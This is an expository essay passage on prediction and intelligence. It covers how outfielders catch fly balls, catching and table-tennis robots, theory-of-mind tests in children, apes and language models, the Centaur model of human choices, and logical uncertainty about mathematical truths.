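The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent rises at the constant rate g/(2v). As McLeod and Dienes (1996) state Chapman's result, the acceleration of the tangent is zero if and only if the fielder is standing where the ball will land.

For example, a ball that leaves at 15 m/s horizontally and 20 m/s vertically lands after 4.1 seconds, 61 metres away. Three fielders in line with its flight would see the following tangents:

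| Time | At the landing point | 10 m too far back | 10 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 2 s | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 3 s | 0.98 | 0.61 | 2.57 |

The fielder who is too far back sees the tangent rise by 0.27, then 0.23, then 0.11. The rise is slowing, so she should run in. The fielder who is too far forward sees it rise faster and faster, because the ball is about to pass over her head, so she should run back.

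The rule also works for a moving fielder. If the fielder who is too far back runs in at a steady 2.45 m/s, she reaches the landing point just as the ball does. The gap between her and the ball then closes at 17.45 m/s, and the tangent rises at a constant 0.28 per second. A solution from Open Book Publishers gets the same result almost without calculation by reversing time, so that the ball flies out of the fielder's hands and the batter is irrelevant. Psychologists use the term "optical acceleration cancellation" for the strategy of running so that the tangent changes at a constant rate.

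McLeod and Dienes questioned whether Chapman's analysis was relevant to real catching, because air resistance prevents real balls from following parabolas. But a fielder who keeps the tangent rising steadily will meet the ball whatever the shape of its flight. When the ball comes down to eye height, its height above her eyes is zero, so the tangent can still be positive only if the horizontal distance is also zero, which means the ball has reached her. She needs enough speed to keep correcting, but no theory of air resistance. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* lists several studies in which catchers adapted their running speed so that optical acceleration stayed close to zero.

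### Keeping the ball on a straight line

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995) raised two objections to Chapman's rule in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*. People are generally poor at judging acceleration by eye, and outfielders find balls hit straight at them harder to catch than balls hit to one side, even though the straight ball is the simplest case for the rule.

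They proposed that fielders attend to the shape of the ball's path against the background, as a camera on the fielder's head would record it. If β is the sideways angle between the ball and home plate, where the batter stands, the slope of that path is tan α/tan β. The fielder runs so that the slope stays constant, which makes the ball appear to climb along a straight line. If the line starts to bend towards the ground, she is not getting under the ball. With this strategy, called the linear optical trajectory, fielders judge curvature, which people do very well, instead of acceleration. It doesn't work for a ball hit straight at the fielder, because β stays at zero and there is no slope to control.

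McBeath and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments, each with two college students who had some outfield experience. A machine launched balls from about 50 metres away. In the first experiment, a camera on a tower filmed the students as they ran between 2 and 15 metres to make 28 catches. A fielder using the straight-line strategy should run along a curve, speeding up and then slowing down. About 71% of the paths curved as predicted and 75% varied in speed as predicted, while only 3% showed the constant speed that the researchers derived from Chapman's rule. In the second experiment, the fielder carried a camera on his shoulder. Over 27 catches, a straight line accounted for a median of 96% of the variation in the ball's path across the picture.

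Each experiment tested only two students, and the second doesn't separate the theories well. In the same footage, the tangent of the elevation angle rose at a nearly constant rate, with a straight line accounting for over 99% of its variation, so the fielders' running also fit Chapman's rule. But McBeath and colleagues observe that outfielders run into walls while chasing uncatchable balls, and tend to take catchable ones on the run when they could have hurried ahead and waited. Both habits count against any theory in which fielders compute a landing point, and make sense if a fielder can tell that she is on course but not when or where the ball will come down.

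Nearly every theory of catching predicts success on an ordinary fly ball, so the useful experiments give the ball an unusual flight. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had people chase virtual balls and altered the balls' vertical motion in mid-flight. The runners responded as optical acceleration cancellation predicts. Their paths fit neither the straight-line strategy nor the theory that a fielder predicts the landing point from a mental model of the flight. Warren concluded in Medical Xpress' *How does an outfielder know where to run for a fly ball?* (2010) that fielders only need to track the optical variable and don't need heavy computation.

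Some real balls behave almost as strangely. In *Paradoxical pop-ups*, McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) describe very high balls that trouble even professionals because their spin makes them loop near the top of their flight. The loop misleads a fielder who follows the usual optical strategies, so she runs first one way and then the other. This is useful evidence that fielders do follow these strategies, since the strategies explain their mistakes as well as their catches.

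### Evidence that people expect gravity

Other experiments suggest that people use knowledge of how balls fall. *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?* (McIntyre, Zago and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of astronauts in orbit, where a ball moved towards the hand at constant speed instead of accelerating as a falling ball does on Earth. At first the astronauts tensed their arms too early, as though the ball were going to speed up. Nothing they saw gave them reason to expect this, so the expectation must have come from an internal model of gravity, some representation in the brain of how gravity changes a ball's motion.

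That experiment concerned the timing of a catch by someone who didn't have to run anywhere. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, looked for the same expectation in running. They start from a formula for the flight time that a fielder could in principle work out as the ball leaves. If she knows the ball's diameter s and sees that it spans an angle θ, its distance is s/θ. Multiplying this by the rate at which its elevation angle is growing, written α̇, gives its upward speed, and the flight time is twice that speed divided by g:

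flight time = 2sα̇/(gθ).

A catcher who assumes Earth's gravity will make a predictable error where gravity is different. If gravity is 10% stronger than she thinks, she will overestimate the flight time by 10% and expect the ball to travel farther than it does. Her path should then shift backwards, away from the ball.

Aguado and López-Moliner tested 12 people in virtual reality and later excluded one because of noisy eye-tracking data. They launched footballs from 40 metres away that landed 3 metres from where the person started, and varied gravity and ball size by 10% in either direction. Each person did 900 trials. The ball vanished after 90% of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they judged that it would have returned to eye height.

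Under stronger gravity people did shift away from the ball, whether it was landing in front of them or behind. A simulated runner who followed optical acceleration cancellation (with a matching rule for sideways movement) didn't reproduce this pattern, even with extra adjustable parameters. The researchers' own model fitted best with a weight of 0.192 on Earth's gravity and 0.808 on the simulated gravity. For the 10% stronger gravity of 10.8 m/s², that means people ran as if it were about 10.6, so they relied mostly on what they saw. Their button presses, made with the ball out of sight, were consistent with a much larger weight on Earth's gravity, about a half.

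This is good evidence that an expectation about gravity affects how people run, though moving 3 metres in more than three seconds is much slower than an outfielder's sprint. It needn't contradict the earlier result. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that under normal gravity, as in Fink's study, their model and optical acceleration cancellation predict almost the same paths. Their simulated runner also keeps watching the ball in flight and revising its estimates of where and when it will land.

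The clearest case of people predicting a ball's position comes from cricket, where a fast delivery bounces before it reaches the batsman and he has little more than half a second to deal with it. Land and McLeod recorded batsmen's eye movements for *From Eye Movements to Actions* (2000). The batsmen watched the ball's release, then moved their eyes to where they expected it to bounce. Their eyes got there before the ball, so they must have predicted the bounce. They then followed the ball for another 100 to 200 milliseconds after it bounced. Good batsmen made the first eye movement sooner than poor ones.

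Chapman's rule also doesn't cover how fielders judge whether a ball is worth chasing, which they do all the time. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) tried to extend the rule to these judgements by accounting for how fast a fielder can run and accelerate. They concluded that people don't use optical acceleration cancellation to judge which balls are catchable.

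### When each strategy is best

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation of why fielders seem to follow a rule while batsmen seem to predict. The researchers built a simulated catcher with no catching rule. At each moment it estimates where the ball is and how fast it is moving, and how uncertain that estimate is. It plans the run that best balances the aims of catching the ball, reducing uncertainty about it and saving energy. Then it takes the first step of the plan, looks again and replans. The researchers set its top speed from Usain Bolt's sprint data, made it slower when running backwards, and blurred its view of anything away from the centre of its gaze.

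The first simulation copied a situation from earlier experiments with people, in which a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from where it would land. The simulated catcher kept its eyes on the ball and ran along a curve, as people had done. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, as Chapman's rule requires, and the ball's image climbed in a straight line. The run also matched two other rules from the literature. Nobody had programmed these patterns into the simulation. They appeared because an efficient run produces them when the catcher can keep watching the ball.

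Belousov and colleagues then varied the conditions and found that a catcher with a very unreliable model of the flight does best to react to what it sees, because a long-range forecast is little better than a guess. If the model is good and the reaction delay takes up much of the flight, the catcher does better to predict. A delay of 200 milliseconds, the figure that Aguado and López-Moliner use, is about 5% of a four-second fly ball but 40% of a half-second delivery in cricket. So it makes sense for an outfielder to rely mainly on the rule and for a batsman to predict. In the simulation, some balls are so fast that the catcher can reach them only by turning away and sprinting. It can't follow a rule about the ball's image while looking away, so it has to rely on a forecast.

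This result weakens an inference that both sides had relied on, from the path a fielder runs to how she chooses it. The simulated catcher forecasts the ball's flight every time it replans, yet to an observer it seems to be following Chapman's rule. So if a fielder keeps the tangent steady on an ordinary ball, we can't tell from her path whether she is forecasting the flight. The simulation also doesn't show that her brain solves an optimisation problem several times a second. She could have learned, through practice, a rule that gives nearly the same run with much less computation.

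### Whether following the rule counts as predicting

*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* presents the visual rules as a counterexample to Premise 1, the claim that intelligence is largely the ability to predict. Catching had seemed to support that claim easily, but neither rule requires the fielder to predict anything about the ball's future location. She only has to move in a particular way relative to its current motion.

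Under the earlier test, a state counts as a prediction if being wrong about the world would be a fault in the state itself. By that test, the steady rise that the fielder tries to maintain is a goal, like the setting on the heating controller. If the tangent's rise slows, she has to run faster, but her aim isn't mistaken. When she sees it slowing, though, she may also believe that the ball will fall short, and she can be wrong about that. A defender of premise 1 can fairly call this belief a prediction in the broad sense, but it is a very coarse one. It covers only whether the ball will come down in front of her, behind her or where she is heading, so a tester who scored it would learn little about how well she catches.

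People can also catch well even though, in research cited by McBeath and colleagues, observers were very poor at working out a ball's destination from its projected path. If outfielders do mostly rely on the rule, much of their skill is in moving so that a simple signal stays reliable, which is closer to steering than to prediction. The batsman's eye movements and the astronauts' early tensing are better examples for premise 1. Any list of human abilities should include catching, but probably not as a plain example of prediction, and a measure of breadth that counted only predictions would miss a good part of the skill.

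### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years until they felt effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and still slow and difficult for us. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

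The algebra behind Chapman's result takes a few lines, and a computer can evaluate gt/(2v) instantly. It is much harder to pick out a small ball against a bright sky, move a heavy body under it and close the fingers before it bounces out. A yardstick based on tasks people find intellectually demanding will leave out most of these skills, as many mental test batteries do.

The paradox is a generalisation about what engineers had found hard, and they have since made a lot of progress. *Becoming a Fruit Ninja* (2026) describes a robot arm that plans its movements from probabilistic estimates of a projectile's flight. It caught 26 of 30 baseball-sized objects that people tossed. Most of its failures happened because the external motion-capture cameras did not detect the object. A simulated arm caught about 98% of the recorded tosses when the researchers replayed them.

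In *Catch It All!*, Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026) tackled a harder problem, catching unfamiliar objects with a seated humanoid robot that has a single onboard camera, a five-fingered hand and a weak wrist. They trained it in simulation in two stages. A "teacher" program learned to catch while receiving the object's exact position. A "student" then learned to imitate the teacher using noisy camera estimates from the previous second. In simulated tests, the teacher caught about 80% of underhand tosses and 60% of overhand ones, and the student caught 54% and 49%. In a second simulator with different contact physics, the student's overhand rate fell to 37%. The student did about 5% worse on irregular shapes than on the simple shapes it had trained on, and about 20% worse on long objects that spin quickly. The physical robot caught soft toys and bags of crisps as well as bouncier objects,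 but it faces only part of the fielder's problem because it stays seated and the tosses start less than three metres away.

Robots are much more advanced at table tennis. The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of 26 balls and kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person. Another humanoid, in *PACE* (2025), uses a learned predictor of where it will hit the ball. Tests without the predictor showed that it was critical to the robot's learning.

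The strongest table tennis robot is Ace, a robotic arm built by Sony. In April 2025, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, it won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals, although it took a game from one of them. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace beat seven of the eight current or formerly ranked professionals it played. External umpires officiated the matches against four of the eight. Ace won all its matches against two of these four players: Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world among women, and Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist. It won half of its matches against another and one in three against the fourth.

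These results come from Sony itself, and all the professionals were meeting Ace for the first time. The conditions also weren't equal, as Burnell and colleagues would require for a human baseline. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) mentions nine cameras around the court, and Sony AI gives the delay in detecting the ball as 8.5 milliseconds. But detecting the ball faster wasn't enough. Once Ace's training included professional shots, it had less time to react, and the engineers added a reward for anticipating the ball's flight and moving early to where it would hit. This change fits Belousov and colleagues' account of what to do when time is short.

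Ace does one task very well. The humanoid that catches crisps is more versatile, but in simulation it drops about half of what it is thrown. An ordinary adult can do both jobs tolerably well with the same eyes and hands. Hirano told Sony AI that she missed being able to read her opponent. Against a person, she guesses from their mood and expectations where they will be waiting for the next serve, but she had no idea what the robot was thinking.

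## Modelling other minds: predicting what people will do

The office worker in the opening example knows that the meeting has moved, yet she expects her colleague to turn up on Tuesday. To predict what he will do, she has to reason from his beliefs rather than from what she knows. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for this ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict their behaviour from them. Theory of mind fits premise 1 better than catching does, because prediction is part of its definition.

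Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and can be used to predict behaviour. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, with four videos of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas. After each video she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as stepping onto a box. She was right on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes came on the video in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it.

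Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had credited the actor with wanting the bananas and knowing how to reach them. But they admitted that she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it, or picked the one showing what she would have done herself. Either way, she would have predicted the actor correctly without considering what he knew.

### The false-belief test

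These explanations are easier to rule out when the actor believes something the observer knows is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test around such a case in 1983. A child hears a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A child who answers from her own knowledge will point to the drawer, while one who takes account of Maxi's outdated belief will point to the cupboard.

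PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page gives the results for two stories of this kind. None of the three- to four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting doesn't explain most of the errors, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered incorrectly usually remembered where the object had started.

Wimmer and Perner also asked children where Maxi would say the chocolate was if he wanted to mislead a rival or help a friend. Maxi wrongly thinks it is in the cupboard, so he should send a friend there and a rival to the drawer, where the chocolate really is. Children who had passed the first part answered correctly 85% of the time. They predicted these self-defeating actions by combining what Maxi believed with what he wanted.

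According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right on such tests, typically in the preschool years. Deaf children with hearing parents often don't reach the same milestones until adolescence. The article attributes the delay to these children not hearing their parents talk about people's thoughts and feelings, which suggests that children learn much of their theory of mind from language.

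But children can pass the two-location test using a simpler rule. Medical Xpress (2021) describes a version with three boxes, in which the chocolate moves from the blue box to the green one and the red one stays empty. Half the time, young children said Maxi would look in the blue box, and half the time they said the red one. They may have reasoned only that Maxi hadn't seen the move and so would get it wrong, which gives the right answer when there are two boxes. The psychologist William Fabricius concludes that the usual version doesn't test theory of mind at all. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) mention several other accounts in which children aged four and over rely on simple rules.

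The test can also underrate children. Bloom and German (2000) point out that it is difficult even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because she has to follow two characters and remember both locations. So neither passing nor failing the test proves what a child understands about minds.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls the general method behind such predictions the intentional stance and compares it with two others. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its position and experience, and what it ought to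 want. They then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

The office worker's prediction about her colleague follows this method. He saw the original invitation and missed the email, so he ought to believe that the meeting is on Tuesday. He wants to attend, so he will come on Tuesday. Dennett's main rule is to credit people with the relevant truths their experience has made available to them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually refers mostly to other beliefs that are true. For example, the colleague has the wrong day because he correctly remembers what the invitation said.

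Dennett also claims that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer. He applies the method to chess computers and, more modestly, to the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. The thermostat is weak support for his claim, because anyone who knows how it works can predict it just as well without mentioning beliefs. It is much harder to predict the colleague that way, since nobody could work out from physics where he will be on Tuesday.

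### Inferring a belief from an action

Dennett's method starts from beliefs and desires, but an observer often has to infer these from what someone has already done. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, set out a mathematical model of how people do this. The approach is known as inverse planning. The observer assumes that people plan sensibly, then asks which beliefs and desires would make the observed action likely. In its simplest form, Bayes' rule gives

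P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

The last term, the prior, is how likely the observer thought each combination was before seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each combination and then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a hungry student comes out of his office and sees a Korean food truck. A second parking space, hidden behind the building, holds either a Mexican truck or nothing. He can stop at the Korean truck or walk on and look round the corner, and he walks on. To begin with, the observer thinks he is equally likely to prefer either food and equally likely to expect the Mexican truck or an empty space. With some made-up but reasonable chances of walking on, the calculation is as follows:

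| He prefers | He expects round the corner | Prior | Chance of walking on | Probability after he walks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican truck | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Mexican | empty space | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Korean | Mexican truck | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Korean | empty space | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The observer has learned about both the man's desire and his belief from a single action. The probability that the man prefers Mexican food has risen from 0.5 to about 0.92, and the probability that he expected the truck has risen from 0.5 to about 0.79.

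Now suppose the Mexican truck is there. He can see it, so the next prediction depends only on what he prefers and no longer on what he expected. If he buys his favourite food nine times in ten, the chance that he will buy Mexican is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1, or about 0.83. If the observer had not seen him walk past the Korean truck, she could only have said 0.5. If he does buy Mexican, her log score is −0.18 instead of −0.69.

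In the full model, the observer also works out what the person can see from each spot and how this changes his beliefs. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually choose the best action but sometimes don't. The chance of each action is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. A β of 2.5 best fitted their first experiment, which makes an option with one more unit of expected utility about twelve times as likely to be chosen as the alternative.

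In that experiment, 16 people watched a triangle move around a simple map with up to two food trucks on it. In one scenario, the triangle passes the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese truck round the corner and goes back. People inferred that it most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner, although none appears in the scene. Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements about desires and 0.78 with their judgements about beliefs. A version of the model in which the triangle always knows where the trucks are couldn't predict the belief judgements at all.

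Baker and colleagues also tested a rule based only on cues in the triangle's movement, such as whether it was heading towards a truck. As with catching, such a rule might explain people's judgements without a model. The rule matched people's belief judgements nearly as well as the full model did, but it did much worse on desires, with a correlation of 0.62. In a second experiment, people had to work out where three hidden food carts were by watching someone who could see them. The rule's correlation with their judgements was 0.61, and the model's was 0.91. This is fairly strong evidence that people use some model of how beliefs and desires lead to action.

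It is less direct evidence about how well people predict behaviour, because the participants explained what the triangle had done and nobody scored them on predicting what it would do next. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios that didn't fit a rational agent, and real people don't always act like one.

### Reasoning about other people's reasoning

A student choosing lunch without thinking about the person watching him is easier to predict than people who each have to anticipate what the others will anticipate. Premack and Woodruff give the example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", and suggest that people become uncomfortable after about four such steps.

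In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Rosemarie Nagel (1995) measured how many steps people reason about each other's choices in a game that rewards it. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random guesses, with an average of 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that way should pick 22, and the next step gives 15. If everyone is perfectly rational, and knows that everyone else is, they all pick 0.

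In the first round, Nagel's players chose about 37 on average, with many guesses near 33 and 22. That made the target about 25, so a player who reasoned two steps ahead came close to winning, while one who reasoned all the way to 0 was far off. The guesses fell towards 0 when the same group played again.

Dennett recommends starting by assuming that people are perfectly rational, then revising downwards as circumstances require. The revision can matter a great deal in Nagel's game, where a player can solve the mathematics completely and still predict badly, because winning requires knowing how far ordinary people are likely to take their reasoning.

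### What children do better than apes

Comparing people with other apes can show whether people stand out more in predicting each other or in understanding the physical world. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks, such as finding a hidden reward or using a tool, tested how well participants understood space, quantities and causes. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, communicate about where something was, follow someone's gaze or work out what someone was trying to do.

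On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each scored about 68% and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, roughly twice as high as either group of apes. If the children had simply been more intelligent in general, they should have done better on both kinds of task.

Critics of the study objected that human experimenters tested all the subjects, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This could account for part of the gap on social tasks, but probably not all of it.

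The result gives premise 2 less support than it seems to. Children of two and a half would almost certainly fail Maxi's test, so their early advantage can't depend on understanding false beliefs. That advantage includes a large lead in learning from others, which may matter more for breadth because a child who can copy a solution doesn't have to discover it, whether the problem involves tools, food or other people.

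Researchers still dispute how well apes predict behaviour. Medical News Today reports an experiment suggesting that great apes can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, apes understand what others want and whether others know something, but it is doubtful that apes understand false beliefs.

### Language models take the tests

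A language model can take the false-belief test as a written story. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent models could pass, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of Kosinski's stories, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe it held chocolate. Small changes to other stories also produced wrong answers.

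Kosinski's published version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used a much stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks had eight stories, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, hints and irony. It did worse on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it. This seemed to be due to caution rather than an inability to infer what the speaker knew. GPT-4 was reluctant to say that the speaker hadn't known, but did well when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker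 knew or didn't know. Llama 2 beat people on the same test, but further checks suggested that its high score came from a bias towards saying that speakers didn't know.

These tests mostly measure whether a model can tell what a character thinks or means. In the office, it matters more to predict what the colleague will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) tests the two separately. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. GPT-4o was right about what characters knew more than 95% of the time, but it predicted their behaviour correctly only about half the time and judged whether they had acted reasonably correctly only about 15% of the time. Both of the lower scores rose above 90% when it was reminded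 of its own answer about what the character knew and prompted to reason step by step, which suggests that it had often failed to use information it already had.

Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025) found a related gap in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. The language models they tested were often good at predicting a partner in simple games but failed to adapt their own play to the prediction. If an opponent always plays rock, a player who predicts this gains nothing unless she plays paper. In this report's terms, the models were worse at steering than at predicting.

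By 2025, the leading models did well on many kinds of written story, but better on some than others. *OmniToM* (2026) tests whether models can state explicitly who believes what. On one of its measures, GPT-5 scored about 89 on false-belief stories and 73 on faux pas, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 96 and 79. Models can also follow long chains of belief. Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did better than adults on questions with six levels of embedding. People find such sentences confusing because they have to hold them in mind, so a high score may reflect memory more than an understanding of people.

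### Centaur and real choices

Maxi and Mary are invented characters, and the test's author decides what they would do. Centaur, a model of human choices, faces a harder test because it has to predict choices that real people made. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made more than ten million choices. The experiments included gambling tasks, memory tests and learning to predict the weather from cards. The researchers scored Centaur only on the participants' responses, so it learned to predict what people did rather than the wording of the instructions.

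The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On this group, Centaur's average log score was −0.44, compared with −0.58 for Llama without the extra training and −0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Although Centaur is a single system, it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

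Centaur also did well on some unseen experiments. In one, the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets but kept the same underlying choices. In another, participants chose among three slot machines, and the training data contained no experiment with exactly three. Centaur's log scores were −0.51 on the first and −0.42 on the second, better than Llama and the specialised models. It also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

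Another test drew on an earlier study in which participants had guessed either what people would do in economic games or what an artificial agent with matching statistics would do. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent. Binz and colleagues count the low score as a success because the original participants had also struggled to predict the agent. That makes sense when judging Centaur as a model of people, but the low score is a weakness when judging its predictive ability, since predicting the agent was just as much a part of the task.

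Centaur's critics doubt that it works as people do. In *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that the model can recall far more digits, and react faster, than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Binz and colleagues didn't test Centaur severely enough, and that predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

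The digit result matters even to someone who wants only good predictions and would keep using Centaur despite the point about explanation. If a model of people recalls more digits than any person could, it has predicted people wrongly, and a user who relied on its average score would not have known.

Centaur's breadth is also disputed. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that all of Centaur's experiments are one task, because in each one the model completes a written story about someone taking part in an experiment. The paper accepts that such models may predict people more and more accurately, but only where the behaviour can be captured in text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) sorts tasks into five domains and finds that Centaur covers quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, but not visual and spatial tasks or tasks that involve the senses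 and movement.

The claim that there is only one task seems too strong, because it would imply that a person who reads instructions and presses keys in 160 experiments has done only one task. But the limitation to text is serious. Much of what people predict about each other depends on a glance or a pause, and Hirano's guesses about where an opponent will wait for a serve would be hard to write down in time.

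### Modelling minds or knowing the test

Ullman suggested that models might have produced the early results by matching patterns in familiar stories. Versions of Maxi's story are common in psychology papers and textbooks, so a model could have learned how such stories usually end. This would explain why a transparent bag made so little difference to GPT-3.5's answer. Ullman also argued that a test can be valid for people but not for machines. A language model was probably trained on the literature on false beliefs, which children haven't read.

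Kosinski replied that if unknown patterns in language are enough to pass these tests, psychologists should also question what the tests measure in people. The three-box experiment gives his reply some support. Young children passed the usual test but guessed when the experimenters added a box, much as GPT-3.5 passed the usual stories but failed when Ullman changed them. It would be inconsistent to treat the change as decisive for the machine and irrelevant for the children. The delays among deaf children also make it plausible that a system could learn something real about minds from language alone.

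*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar worry about Centaur, that it may predict choices without taking the tasks themselves into account. For example, someone who has chosen the same slot machine nine times will probably choose it again, and a model could predict this without knowing what a slot machine is. Binz and colleagues can reply that Centaur also did well on unfamiliar experiments, which it shouldn't have done if it had merely memorised the old ones. But the rule that people repeat their choices would carry over easily to a new experiment, such as one that replaces spaceships with magic carpets.

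Under Dennett's approach, we can judge both cases by asking what best predicts the system's answers in new situations. If a model still tracks what a character has seen when the bag is transparent, the label is in a foreign language or a friend has given the secret away, it is useful to credit the model with beliefs about beliefs. If it gives the story's usual ending whatever changes, a list of familiar stories predicts its answers better. GPT-3.5 looked more like the second kind of system in Ullman's tests. GPT-4's results under Kosinski's stricter scoring are harder to explain that way, although *SimpleToM* suggests that a closely related model could identify what a character believed and still not use it to predict what she would do.

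## Proving theorems: whether mathematics is a kind of prediction

Unlike the office worker's colleague, who could still surprise her on Tuesday, a theorem already follows from the axioms, the starting assumptions of its subject. An ideal reasoner who saw every consequence of the axioms would have nothing to forecast. But working mathematicians see very few of those consequences directly, and they can remain unsure about a conjecture for their whole careers.

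In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which is closely connected with how often prime numbers occur, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the conclusion didn't surprise mathematicians, who had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Their assumption was a prediction in the broad sense of the word.

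### Betting on a digit of pi

Probability theory in its usual form does not allow such predictions. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, then in the logician's sense every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfect reasoner must then be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same reasoner must be certain that it is false. For someone who hasn't worked out the digit, the sensible probability is about 10%, which breaks the rules whether B is true or false.

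The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this problem in 1967 in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. The paper opens with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than she could win. Hacking proposed demanding certainty about a logical truth only from someone who knows that it is one. This allows her to give a particular digit a probability of 10%, but it doesn't explain why 10% is better than 60%.

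Garrabrant and his colleagues, then at MIRI, tried to fill that gap. They distinguish uncertainty about a coin toss, which thinking can't remove, from logical uncertainty, which a person can reduce by thinking alone. Their theory, logical induction, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one by one, and the prices are supposed to become accurate before the proofs arrive.

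A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits have no limit.

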